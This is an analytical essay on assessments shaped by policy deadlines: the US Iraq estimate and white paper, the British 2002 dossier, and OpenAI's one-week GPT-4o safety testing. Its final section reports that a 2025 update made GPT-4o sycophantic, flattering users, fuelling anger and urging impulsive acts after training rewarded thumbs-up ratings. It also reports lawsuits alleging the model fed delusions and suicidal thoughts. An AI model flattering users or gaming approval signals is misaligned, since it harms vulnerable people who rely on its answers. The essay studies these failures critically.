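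Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, published much of a July draft, which has the same illustrations as the October version and many of the same arguments. He found that every change between the two strengthened the charges against Iraq, and that the changes closely followed suggestions from a Pentagon policy office. He concluded that the CIA had rewritten the paper to suit the administration.

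The Senate committee heard a more mundane explanation. Officials thought the draft's summary was weak, and by the time they got round to improving it, the estimate was under way. They decided to declassify the estimate's key judgements and use those instead. This would also keep the two papers consistent and satisfy Congress's request for a public version. The two accounts are compatible. A paper requested to support a policy later gained the authority of an estimate, and it would have been published with alarming conclusions whoever edited it.

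The white paper is the ratifying assessment in this case. The estimate itself is harder to put in that category, since Graham, one of the senators who requested it, opposed the war. The Senate committee's comparison shows how the wording changed between the two:

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | "We judge that Iraq has some" | "Iraq has some", with a mention of possible use against the US homeland |
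| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", with no mention of the lack of information |
| Purpose of the drones | Probably biological attack; the Air Force disagrees | "Most analysts" believe it is probably biological attack |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department disagrees with most agencies | "Some" specialists disagree with most others |

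The officer responsible for the white paper said he had removed "we" for reasons of style, because he didn't know whether the intelligence agencies or the government as a whole would be the named author. That may be true, but a similar paper from 1998 had conveyed doubt with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Officials omitted the names of dissenting agencies because they feared that Iraq would learn which cover stories American experts found believable.

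Some of the edits made Iraq look less dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) points out that the white paper omits the 500-tonne figure and a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered agents. But the white paper also omits a judgement that bore directly on the vote. The agencies thought Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the moment, because such attacks would give Washington a stronger case for war. They thought he would probably attempt them if he feared for his regime's survival, though they had low confidence in their ability to predict when he would use his weapons. A senator could reasonably have read this as an argument against invading.

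Graham and Levin asked for more of the estimate to be made public. Tenet released more material in a letter on 7 October, including the view that an American attack would make Saddam more likely to use his weapons. On 9 October, the day before the House voted, the CIA refused to release any more of the estimate, as NNBW reported.

### Political pressure or old assumptions?

Paul Pillar was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia in 2002, so he received the request for a white paper. He has since argued that the administration had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify it publicly. On this view, the errors in the estimate matter less than the fact that the White House never asked for one.

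Pillar also thinks political pressure affected the analysis, though rarely through a direct order. In a 2006 talk quoted by Prados, he described analysts' wish "to avoid the unpleasantness of putting unwelcome assessments on the desks of policymakers". John Huizenga had made much the same observation about analysts during the Vietnam War.

The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements on Iraq's weapons. It looked into Cheney's visits to the CIA, which participants described as fact-finding. A senior CIA official put the number of visits at five to eight between September 2001 and February 2003. The WMD Commission also found no political pressure. It blamed thin intelligence, weak checking of sources and a reasonable hypothesis that had "hardened into a presumption".

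The presumption had an understandable origin. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they had thought, and they were determined not to be fooled again. So when inspectors or informants reported no weapons, many analysts took it as evidence of Iraqi deception. "In many ways, we were prisoners of our own history," Tenet later wrote in his memoir.

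Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, also gave more weight to assumptions than to political pressure. But he criticised the inquiries for relying too much on hindsight. He thought Saddam's record made it reasonable to believe that Iraq still had weapons. Better methods, in his view, would mostly have made the analysts less certain.

Their interviews may have missed the pressure Pillar describes. An analyst can truthfully deny changing a conclusion if he never seriously considered another one, and few people would admit to slanting their work. The Senate committee also lacked the president's daily intelligence briefs, which the White House refused to hand over, although the WMD Commission did see the relevant ones.

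The dates are better evidence that pressure was not the main cause. The CIA took its position on the tubes in April 2001, before the attacks of 11 September and sixteen months before Cheney's speech, so the administration's push for war cannot explain it. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, though the British were more cautious about the tubes.

Pressure might still have affected how the position developed. In March 2002 the CIA wrote that Iraq "may be trying" to revive its centrifuge programme, and by August it wrote that Iraq had begun, though its evidence on the tubes had hardly improved. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift between the earlier assessments and the estimate suggests undue political influence but doesn't prove it. That seems about right, because analysts would have become more confident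 over those months whether they wanted to please the White House or took each new purchase as confirmation of what they already believed.

Pillar's claim about how the administration used intelligence is better supported, because it does not depend on what analysts felt and officials requested a public paper four months before anyone ordered an estimate. Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, has a theory linking such behaviour to leaders' public commitments.

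### Would six more months have helped?

Most analysts the Senate committee interviewed thought that more time would have improved the wording but not changed their main judgements. The committee agreed, concluding that none of the fundamental flaws resulted from the deadline. The WMD Commission gave time pressure slightly more weight, saying it "may have hampered" the normal review.

The analysts are not ideal witnesses, since those who had been wrong were being asked whether more time would have changed their conclusions. An Energy Department analyst was more hopeful, and thought more time might have let the agencies set out contradictory evidence and understand one another's views better. Another analyst regretted that the usual months of meetings, with "a little bit of blood on the floor", never happened.

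Outside reviewers could have caught some of the weaker reasoning. The claim about large new chemical stocks, for example, rested mainly on a judgement that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgement depended largely on treating the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of such activity. If each of three steps in an argument like this had a 70% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, the conclusion would have only a 34% chance. The estimate did not carry these doubts through to its conclusion, and a reviewer with a few weeks to trace the claim back to the truck might well have noticed.

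An extra six months would have helped with the tubes only if someone had forced the two sides to compare evidence. By the time Tenet ordered the estimate, the agencies had been arguing about the tubes for nearly a year and a half, and the CIA had already declined to look up the Italian rocket.

The agencies also had almost six months between finishing the estimate and the invasion, and they got much better information in that time. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency investigated the tubes and found the evidence in Iraq consistent with the government's explanation that they were for rockets. The CIA responded with reports suggesting that Iraq had fooled the inspectors. Other inspectors visited an institute that the agencies had named as a biological weapons site and found no evidence of weapons work, which many analysts attributed to the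 inspectors' inexperience.

The information about mobile biological weapons plants had a similar problem. Most of it came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him spread within the agencies after October, but Secretary of State Colin Powell had not heard them when he presented the case for war to the UN in February 2003.

These months are an imperfect test of what a longer deadline would have done, because the agencies had already published their conclusions and the president had repeated them on television. Retracting those conclusions would have been far more embarrassing than revising a draft. Still, these months make it unlikely that more time and new facts alone would have corrected the estimate.

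With more time, the estimate would probably have been less confident. It would have said that Iraq "may have" weapons, and would not have used "most agencies" to describe an even split. It is uncertain whether that would have changed the votes. To defeat the resolution, 28 senators or 82 representatives would have had to switch sides. In 2004 Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, doubted that "the votes would have been there" if Congress had known what his committee later discovered, according to Priest. His Democratic vice chairman, John Rockefeller, said that Congress would not have authorised the war, PBS (2004) reported. But both men were talking about what they knew after the invasion, which was much more than they could have learned from a better-worded estimate.

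The Senate committee thought the agencies should have begun an estimate without waiting for senators to ask. If officials had requested one on 8 May, when they asked for the public paper, the agencies would have had almost five months to write it and still deliver it on 1 October.

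## Iraq 2002: the British dossier written to support a policy

On 24 September 2002, a week before the American agencies approved their estimate, the British government published the dossier *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Parliament returned early from its summer break to debate it. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry into the war found in *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002* (2016) that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt.

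In February 2002 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, commissioned a public paper on weapons programmes in Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. When the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, read a draft in March, he asked whether Iraq should come first. He wrote that the paper had "to show why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq" and that it did "not quite do this yet". Officials then prepared a separate paper on Iraq. By June the Foreign Office was advising against publishing the two papers together, partly because readers might make "awkward comparisons" between Iraq and the other countries.

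### What Blair had committed himself to

The best-known evidence of the government's intentions is the minutes of a meeting Blair held on 23 July, which *The Times* of London revealed in 2005. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had just returned from Washington. According to PBS's *Text of Downing Street Memo*, he told the meeting that President Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force, but that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Straw called the case for war "thin", because Iraq had less weapons capability than Libya, North Korea or Iran. Those present concluded that officials should assume Britain would take part in any military action, but that the government needed a fuller picture of American plans before making firm decisions.

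In *The Secret Way to War*, Danner (2005) argued that the minute confirms Bush had decided on war by July 2002. The minute is good evidence that Dearlove, the British spy chief, believed this, and he also reported hearing in Washington that the decision "had already been taken". But it is a British official's note of Dearlove's account of what Americans had told him. Dearlove later told Chilcot that his remark about fixing the facts referred to attempts to connect Iraq with terrorism, which he disagreed with.

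The minute is weaker evidence about Blair, since governments often plan for wars they have not decided to fight. Five days later, though, he sent Bush a private note that opened "I will be with you, whatever". The note listed what a coalition would require, including a public case. Blair thought evidence about Iraq's weapons, its nuclear ambitions and, "as seems possible", a link to al-Qaeda would be "hugely persuasive over here". His foreign policy adviser, Sir David Manning, had told him the previous week that the connection between Iraq, terrorism and these weapons was "not proven at best".

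On 30 August Blair complained to his staff that he and Bush had been "outed" as having decided on war when they had taken no decisions. He may have meant it, and the documents do not prove that he could no longer back out of a war. But on 3 September he committed himself to publishing a case against Iraq, telling reporters that the dossier would appear within weeks. He said he had originally meant to wait until "we'd actually taken the key decisions". He also told them what to expect from the dossier, saying that Saddam was "without any question" still trying to develop chemical, biological and potentially nuclear weapons. After that, it would have been embarrassing to publish a dossier full of doubts or to publish none at all.

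### A secret committee writes for the public

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) brings together the heads of Britain's three intelligence agencies, the Chief of Defence Intelligence and senior officials from the main departments. Normally its Assessments Staff draft a paper and specialists from across government review it. The committee then discusses the paper and sends it to ministers in secret, with the main conclusions at the front. Ministers can ask the chairman why the paper calls something "probable".

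Newspaper readers can't do that, and the committee had never published anything like the dossier. The committee's chairman, John Scarlett, said intelligence officials had no experience of writing for the public and would need a "golden pen", according to John Williams, the Foreign Office's press secretary.

On 5 September Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, chaired a meeting that agreed the dossier's outline. The last section was to explain why Britain could no longer rely on containment and "why we should act now". Six days later Blair asked for Parliament to be recalled in the week of 23 September and promised the dossier by then. That left the Assessments Staff less than two weeks to finish it. They produced four drafts, dated 10, 16, 19 and 20 September.

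Blair usually only read the committee's papers, but this time he and his staff sent comments on the drafts. On 11 September an Assessments Staff official told the agencies that Downing Street wanted the document "to be as strong as possible" within the limits of the intelligence, and made a "last (!) call" for material. The committee met the same day and agreed that the dossier should convey rising concern "accurately but dramatically".

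Some of the hardening came from the committee rather than Downing Street. On 4 September it discussed a secret paper on how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons. Julian Miller, who ran the Assessments Staff, recalled that the draft was full of caveats, and that one member urged the committee to tell ministers clearly that Saddam had the weapons. The others agreed, and the final version, dated 9 September, begins with the unqualified judgement that Iraq had a capability in chemical and biological weapons and that Saddam was "prepared to use it". The paper was advice to ministers, written through the usual channels. But the committee met the day after Blair's press conference, and its members already expected that some of the new intelligence might have to go into the dossier.

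### Forty-five minutes

The dossier's most famous claim came from a report that reached MI6 on 29 August, according to The Independent. An established source had passed on information from a senior Iraqi officer about how quickly Iraqi forces could use chemical and biological weapons. The wording changed several times in the following weeks:

| Date | Document | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Secret JIC assessment | Munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes" |
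| 10 September | First draft, summary | Iraq "could deploy such weapons within 45 minutes" of an order |
| 16 September | Second draft, main text | Iraq's military "may be able to deploy" them within 45 minutes |
| 19 September | Third draft, main text | "May be able" becomes "are able" |
| 24 September | Blair's foreword | Iraqi planning allows "some of the WMD to be ready within 45 minutes" |

The first change was the most misleading. It replaced "with military units and ready for firing", which suggests the battlefield shells and rockets that the intelligence was about, with "deploy such weapons", which could just as well mean a missile aimed at a city.

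On 19 September Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, asked what headline "we want" in London's *Evening Standard* on the day the dossier came out. The paper's headline was "45 Minutes From Attack". When an MP asked in Parliament in 2004 why the government had not corrected the headline, Blair replied that he would be happier if he could choose the *Standard*'s headlines (Hansard 2004).

In the same email Powell objected to the draft's statement that Saddam was willing to use chemical and biological weapons "if he believes his regime is under threat". He called this "a bit of a problem", because it supported the argument that only an attack on Iraq would create the danger. Scarlett's staff removed the condition. Scarlett later said that Powell's email had prompted them to look again, but that the decision was a professional one. He explained that recent intelligence suggested Saddam also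 wanted the weapons to dominate his neighbours, so the condition made him sound too defensive. That was a reasonable argument for adding a sentence about Saddam's regional ambitions, but a poor one for leaving readers unaware that an invasion might bring about the attack they feared.

Blair's published foreword also left out a statement from Campbell's first draft that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London. MI6 withdrew the 45-minute report in September 2004.

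### The specialists and the report they could not read

Early on 17 September an analyst on the Defence Intelligence Staff, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence branch, sent line-by-line objections to the second draft. The draft's summary said that Iraq "has continued to produce chemical and biological agents", but for chemical agents the analyst would accept only "has probably". Because the 45-minute claim rested on a single source, the analyst proposed the wording "intelligence suggests". Another sentence began "Intelligence confirms that Iraq has continued to produce chemical agent", and the analyst called the word "confirms" "totally inappropriate".

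The published dossier replaced "confirms" with "shows", a word the same analyst had called too strong elsewhere in the draft. The summary still included the claim of continued production without a "probably", and the 45-minute claim was firmer than in the draft.

Campbell had also sent comments on 17 September. At a later inquiry, Tony Cragg, the deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, agreed with a questioner that Scarlett had tightened the language to suit Campbell instead of the specialists. Scarlett said officials had discussed the specialists' points at a meeting before Campbell's comments arrived.

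Brian Jones, who headed the section covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, put his own concerns in writing on 19 September. His superiors answered that new intelligence had settled the matter but was too sensitive for him and his staff to see.

This was an MI6 report of 11 September from a source it described as "on trial". MI6 was not in direct contact with the source. It sent the report to a short list of senior officials that did not include Cragg or the Chief of Defence Intelligence, Air Marshal Joe French. French nevertheless read Jones's objections and said he was content with the dossier.

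The specialists would have had good questions about the report. According to the source, Iraq had sped up production of chemical and biological agents but had ordered factories to stop about two weeks earlier. Dearlove summarized this to Scarlett by telephone as "Production closed down but sufficient stocks already". The report was therefore better evidence of recent production than of continuing production. Chilcot describes the report in detail and mentions nothing in it about how fast Iraq could fire its weapons, so it could not have answered the objection to the 45-minute claim.

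Dearlove and Scarlett still disagree about whether the dossier used the report. Dearlove told Chilcot that he had "put [his] foot down" and kept the material out. Scarlett said it "did famously influence" the text. They may both be right, because the drafters could have left out every detail of the report and still written more confidently after reading it. Dearlove had warned Blair on 12 September that the source was unproven.

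MI6 had a real reason for secrecy, since Dearlove feared that Saddam would lock up his weapons scientists if the information became public. But this was a much weaker reason for withholding the information from a specialist who already handled secret intelligence than for not printing it.

Defence Intelligence won one of its arguments. An early draft warned that Iraq could build a crude nuclear device within months. An analyst complained about this in an email headed "Non-existent Iraqi INDs" (improvised nuclear devices), and the warning was gone by the second draft. Scarlett told Campbell that no intelligence supported it.

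### "Owned" by the chairman

The government's main defence is that Scarlett controlled the text. At his request, Campbell put Scarlett's responsibility in writing on 9 September, adding that nothing should appear unless Scarlett and the agencies were "100 percent happy" with it. In June 2003 Scarlett told Blair that nobody had tried to overrule him or the committee.

The drafts largely support him. Campbell asked whether the dossier could say that Iraq had "secured" uranium from Africa, but in the published version Iraq had only "sought" it. He also wanted to say that certain machines were "required" for enriching uranium, but the drafters kept "could be used". Scarlett rejected Blair's suggestion to reorder a chapter and toned down the passage on the aluminium tubes. Campbell himself had asked for less rhetoric.

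So Scarlett could refuse to print claims he thought untrue, but he did not decide whether to publish the dossier, when, or for what purpose. Blair later said it was important that the dossier "made the best case we could make", provided the JIC owned it. Even an honest analyst who is asked for the best case will leave out things they would include if asked how strong the case is.

It was also unclear who was responsible for the foreword, which Campbell drafted after talking to Blair. Scarlett checked it for accuracy and suggested changes, but he regarded it as the prime minister's policy statement and left "beyond doubt" alone. Chilcot saw comments from only two other committee members. One of them, Simon Webb of the Ministry of Defence, wanted to change a reference to the committee's "papers" to its "work" to make a freedom of information request less likely to succeed. *Iraq WMD assessments,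 July to September 2002*, a later chapter of Chilcot's report, concludes that Downing Street showed the committee the foreword because it expected members to raise any concerns. Downing Street and the committee could therefore each believe that the other was responsible for "beyond doubt".

### Three inquiries

Lord Hutton, a judge, investigated the death of David Kelly, a government weapons expert who killed himself in July 2003 after becoming publicly known as the source of a BBC report. The BBC had alleged that the government probably knew the 45-minute claim was wrong before publishing it. Hutton examined whether Downing Street had knowingly used false intelligence and whether it had pressed the committee into making particular statements. He considered the reliability of the intelligence outside his remit.

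In January 2004 Hutton found that the JIC had fully approved the dossier, according to the conclusions published by the Acronym Institute. According to CBC News' *Hutton Inquiry*, he cleared Downing Street of the BBC's charge but thought that Scarlett might have been "subconsciously influenced" by Blair's wish for a convincing document. This concession is significant because, if Scarlett did not notice the influence, his approval could not have protected the text from it.

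Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led an inquiry into the question Hutton had left out. His committee spent five months comparing the intelligence with what investigators found in Iraq, the Arms Control Association reported. In July 2004 it found no deliberate distortion, but it was struck by the "relative thinness" of the intelligence behind the JIC's firmer judgements in September 2002. Butler thought the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without an explanation of which weapons it referred to. He also thought Jones had been right to raise concerns, and that managers should have let the experts see the secret report. In his view, publishing the dossier under the JIC's name had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear.

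Chilcot's inquiry into the whole war reported in 2016 and found no evidence that Downing Street had "improperly influenced the text". But it found that the dossier was designed to "make the case" for urgent action, and that the JIC should have told Blair that the intelligence did not put the matter beyond doubt. Chilcot said this criticism did not depend on hindsight.

All three inquiries cleared Downing Street of improper interference, so they differ mainly over how much weight the committee's approval deserved. Hutton thought it largely settled the matter. Butler thought the committee's authority had made weak evidence look stronger, and Chilcot blamed the committee for failing to correct the prime minister. Butler and Chilcot are more convincing because they examined the intelligence that the committee was approving.

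All of this could have happened without anyone lying. Even Williams, who opposed the dossier, later said he'd had "no inkling" that Iraq might no longer have the weapons.

### Signs visible in September 2002

The public could have noticed that Blair announced the dossier's conclusion three weeks before publishing it, and that he had first planned to publish only after deciding what to do. Besides describing Iraq's weapons, the foreword argued that containment had not worked well enough and that other countries would have to act if Saddam obstructed inspectors. The specialists had objected in writing, but the dossier did not mention any disagreement among them, unlike the American estimate, which printed its dissents.

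Officials also had an outline ending in "why we should act now" before the committee had agreed to take on the dossier. When Downing Street asked for extra material, it mostly wanted evidence that would strengthen the case. On 17 September Powell told Scarlett that the draft did "nothing to demonstrate a threat, let alone an imminent threat", but added that he was not asking for changes. He wanted to manage expectations at the launch instead.

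Officials' response to weak evidence is the clearest sign that this was a ratifying assessment. In early September, one of Straw's advisers wrote that he was surprised the draft had no stronger material, and called publishing the strongest material available "a political imperative". In August, Williams had written a note asking Straw to persuade Blair to drop the dossier, arguing that the government should not try to prove what the UN inspectors could not. Blair announced the dossier before anyone replied to the note.

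## GPT-4o: a week of testing before a fixed launch date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model for ChatGPT that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. The company's leaders had set that date before staff began their final safety tests. Staff had one week to check the finished version for catastrophic dangers, such as an ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and they found nothing that barred a launch.

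OpenAI later faced lawsuits over a different kind of harm. Users and their families say that GPT-4o fed delusions or suicidal thoughts, in some cases over months of conversation. Whether more testing would have prevented this depends on what the testers were looking for.

### The date, the party and the fallback plan

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported on the launch in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people, who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, said that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to speed through a new testing protocol to meet the launch date set by the company's leaders. The protocol came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for tracking catastrophic risks, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it.

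Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three said the company planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process." The invitation is the best-known detail of the story, but a party is easy to cancel, so the invitation is weak evidence of commitment and matters less than the launch date.

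A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week. He thought that was long enough to complete them but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She also said OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future. The company was later reported to have cut testing time for its o3 model.

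The critics and the company agreed that testing took a week but disagreed about whether that was acceptable. Even the critics did not say that the model was dangerous. According to the *Post*, employees had expected it to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

The preparedness team had anticipated the problem. In April its representative spoke to company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held "dry runs" and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model was ready. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leaders, that the group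 would have little time to study them.

The fallback plan is the best evidence that the tests were more than a formality. It made acting on a bad result much easier, because leaders could switch to the earlier version and keep the date. But it would not have helped if the earlier version had the same flaw and the first round of tests had missed it. The plan also meant that OpenAI expected to launch some version on 13 May whatever the testers found. The only public evidence for the plan is the account of an anonymous employee who was defending his own team's work.

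### Ten weeks of testing or one?

More than 100 outside red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Their access lasted nearly four months, while the week of testing involved different people testing different things.

| Testing | When | What the testers were looking for |
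|---|---|---|
| Outside red-teaming | Early March to late June | Harmful content, bias, privacy problems and other risks, especially in speech |
| Catastrophic-risk tests on earlier versions | During training and development | Help with cyberattacks or weapons, persuasion, ability to act autonomously |
| Catastrophic-risk tests on the final version | One week before launch | The same four risks |
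| Tests by METR and Apollo Research | After launch | Autonomy and scheming |

The card's description of the catastrophic-risk tests mentions "a final sweep before model launch". This was almost certainly the week of testing that the *Post* reported, since the preparedness team couldn't start until it had the finished model.

The red-teamers had much longer, though some of their time came after the launch. miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* puts the part before launch at about two and a half months, but notes that this is inferred from the dates and that nobody has said how long each person had access. Ten people took part in the first of four phases, 30 in the second and 65 in each of the last two. OpenAI did not date the phases, so it is unclear how many were over by 13 May.

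The red-teamers mainly examined speech, a feature that most users did not have yet. The version launched in May answered only in text. In the last phase of testing, the red-teamers talked to the model through its voice mode in the iPhone app.

OpenAI did postpone the voice feature until the autumn because safety tests were continuing, according to The Decoder's July article *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. Held cited the delay in the company's defence, while The Decoder took it as another sign of haste, because many users had expected to get voice immediately. Both readings are fair, since OpenAI delayed the feature for testing but had encouraged people to expect it before that testing was finished.

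OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. The card does not date the tests, but it combines results that executives must have had in May with others that probably came later. In one study of persuasion, more than 3,800 people listened to audio clips or talked to the model, and researchers surveyed them again a week later. The study could hardly have fitted into the compressed week, and it dealt with voice, which OpenAI had not yet released.

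### Did the rush change the result?

Under the Preparedness Framework, a "high" score in any category would have barred the release until safeguards brought it down to "medium". The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o low for cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. In cybersecurity, the model was far below the "high" threshold. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 19% of hacking exercises at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself and survive on its own, though it completed some of the steps.

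Outside tests after the launch gave results similar to those from the week of testing, which could have underestimated the model because it was rushed. METR ran GPT-4o on 86 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo judged the model unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning gaming its overseers to achieve a goal. The card reports no equivalent outside check of the biological tests.

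More time would therefore probably have produced the same ratings. This is somewhat reassuring about GPT-4o, but it is little evidence of how well the process would have worked for a model closer to a risk threshold, when the advisers would have needed time to debate the results.

### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company withdrew the update within days, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

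Part of the problem began in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

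Before a launch, OpenAI's staff test a new version on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and assess its personality. They also run safety evaluations, which can block a launch. In 2025 these evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered the model's answers about suicide and health. Experienced staff chat with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at their ratings, preferences and usage.

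The April update did well on the question sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the launch process included no specific test for it.

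Managers then relied on the good numbers despite a few colleagues' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor way to catch flattery. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then judged it partly by how many it earned, so a model that flatters users should do well on that measure.

OpenAI does not mention a deadline in its account of the April 2025 launch. The company had expected a subtle change and had not announced it in advance, so a delay would have broken no public promise. Because a delay had so little downside, even a vague warning from experienced testers justified a few more days of work. Testers had too little time in May 2024, whereas in April 2025 they gave their warning before the launch and managers discounted it.

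OpenAI withdrew the update quickly. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday staff could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night they changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could restore it because the company runs the model on its own computers and still had the old version, but doing so could not undo the effects of advice that people had already taken.

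Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to consider blocking a launch based on testers' impressions of these problems, even if the A/B results looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some versions early. The promise about impressions will be the hardest to keep, because testers' concerns will often prove unfounded, and a manager who delays a popular update over them will have no metric to justify the delay.

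### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents said in their original complaint that Altman had moved the launch date up to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible".

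The parents' *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, goes into more detail. Some of its claims about the launch have support elsewhere, and others have little or none:

| Allegation | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI did its safety evaluation in one week | The preparedness team's representative confirmed this for the catastrophic-risk tests. Red-teaming had begun in March |
| It had planned months of evaluation | The *Post* did not report this |
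| Altman moved the launch to 13 May, a day before a Google event | The *Post* reported only that leaders set the date |
| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming | The *Post* reported complaints from employees but did not mention Altman overruling them |
| The rushed launch set off an exodus of safety researchers | Jan Leike resigned days later and criticised the company's safety culture. Ilya Sutskever's resignation also followed, but he had been absent since Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023 |

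The complaint attributes the one-week claim to "reports" and quotes the same remark about the party as the *Post*. It also quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, describing safety work as "rushed and not very solid". Saunders resigned in February 2024, so he can't have been describing the May tests firsthand.

Later plaintiffs have repeated the story. Jacob Irwin spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities with what his lawyers call an AI-related delusional disorder, and the *J. Irwin Amended OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that a decision to "curtail safety testing" was to blame. Two complaints from June 2026, the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), allege that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a single week, and both include the quotation about the party. Repeating the claim in more lawsuits does not make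 it better supported, but internal emails or sworn testimony could settle who asked for more time and who refused.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the cases, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. By 1 December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs had not yet proved their claims about the launch, and the two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

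Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects how much the week of testing matters to the case. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a maker can be responsible for a defect even if it was careful. If it is a service, as OpenAI contends, the families would depend more on showing negligence, and evidence of hurried testing would matter more.

State governments have brought separate cases against OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that it rushed from one release to the next with insufficient testing, and they present sycophancy as a way of making users dependent. To win on their main charge,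 they would have to show that OpenAI misled the public, but not necessarily that a longer test would have saved anyone.

### What the testers were looking for

The compressed tests covered cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy, and were not designed to find the harms described in these lawsuits. The persuasion test came closest, but it measured whether articles, audio clips and conversations changed people's political views. OpenAI did not test whether a lonely teenager would come to rely on the model, or how it would answer him after he had confided in it for months.

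Both the red-teamers and OpenAI's ordinary content tests covered self-harm. The Raines' lawyers make their best point about the method of those tests. They cite the system card for GPT-5, a later model, which reports how well GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions. GPT-4o scored 100% when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. A second week of single-question tests would presumably not have revealed this weakness.

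Red-teamers held longer conversations with GPT-4o from the second phase onwards, so the lawyers go too far in inferring that OpenAI had judged its safety "almost entirely" by single questions. But even those testers had only a few months with the model, and most probably had less, while Adam Raine used ChatGPT regularly for about seven months. To find out how the model behaves after that long, a developer would have to simulate such a history or watch real users after the launch.

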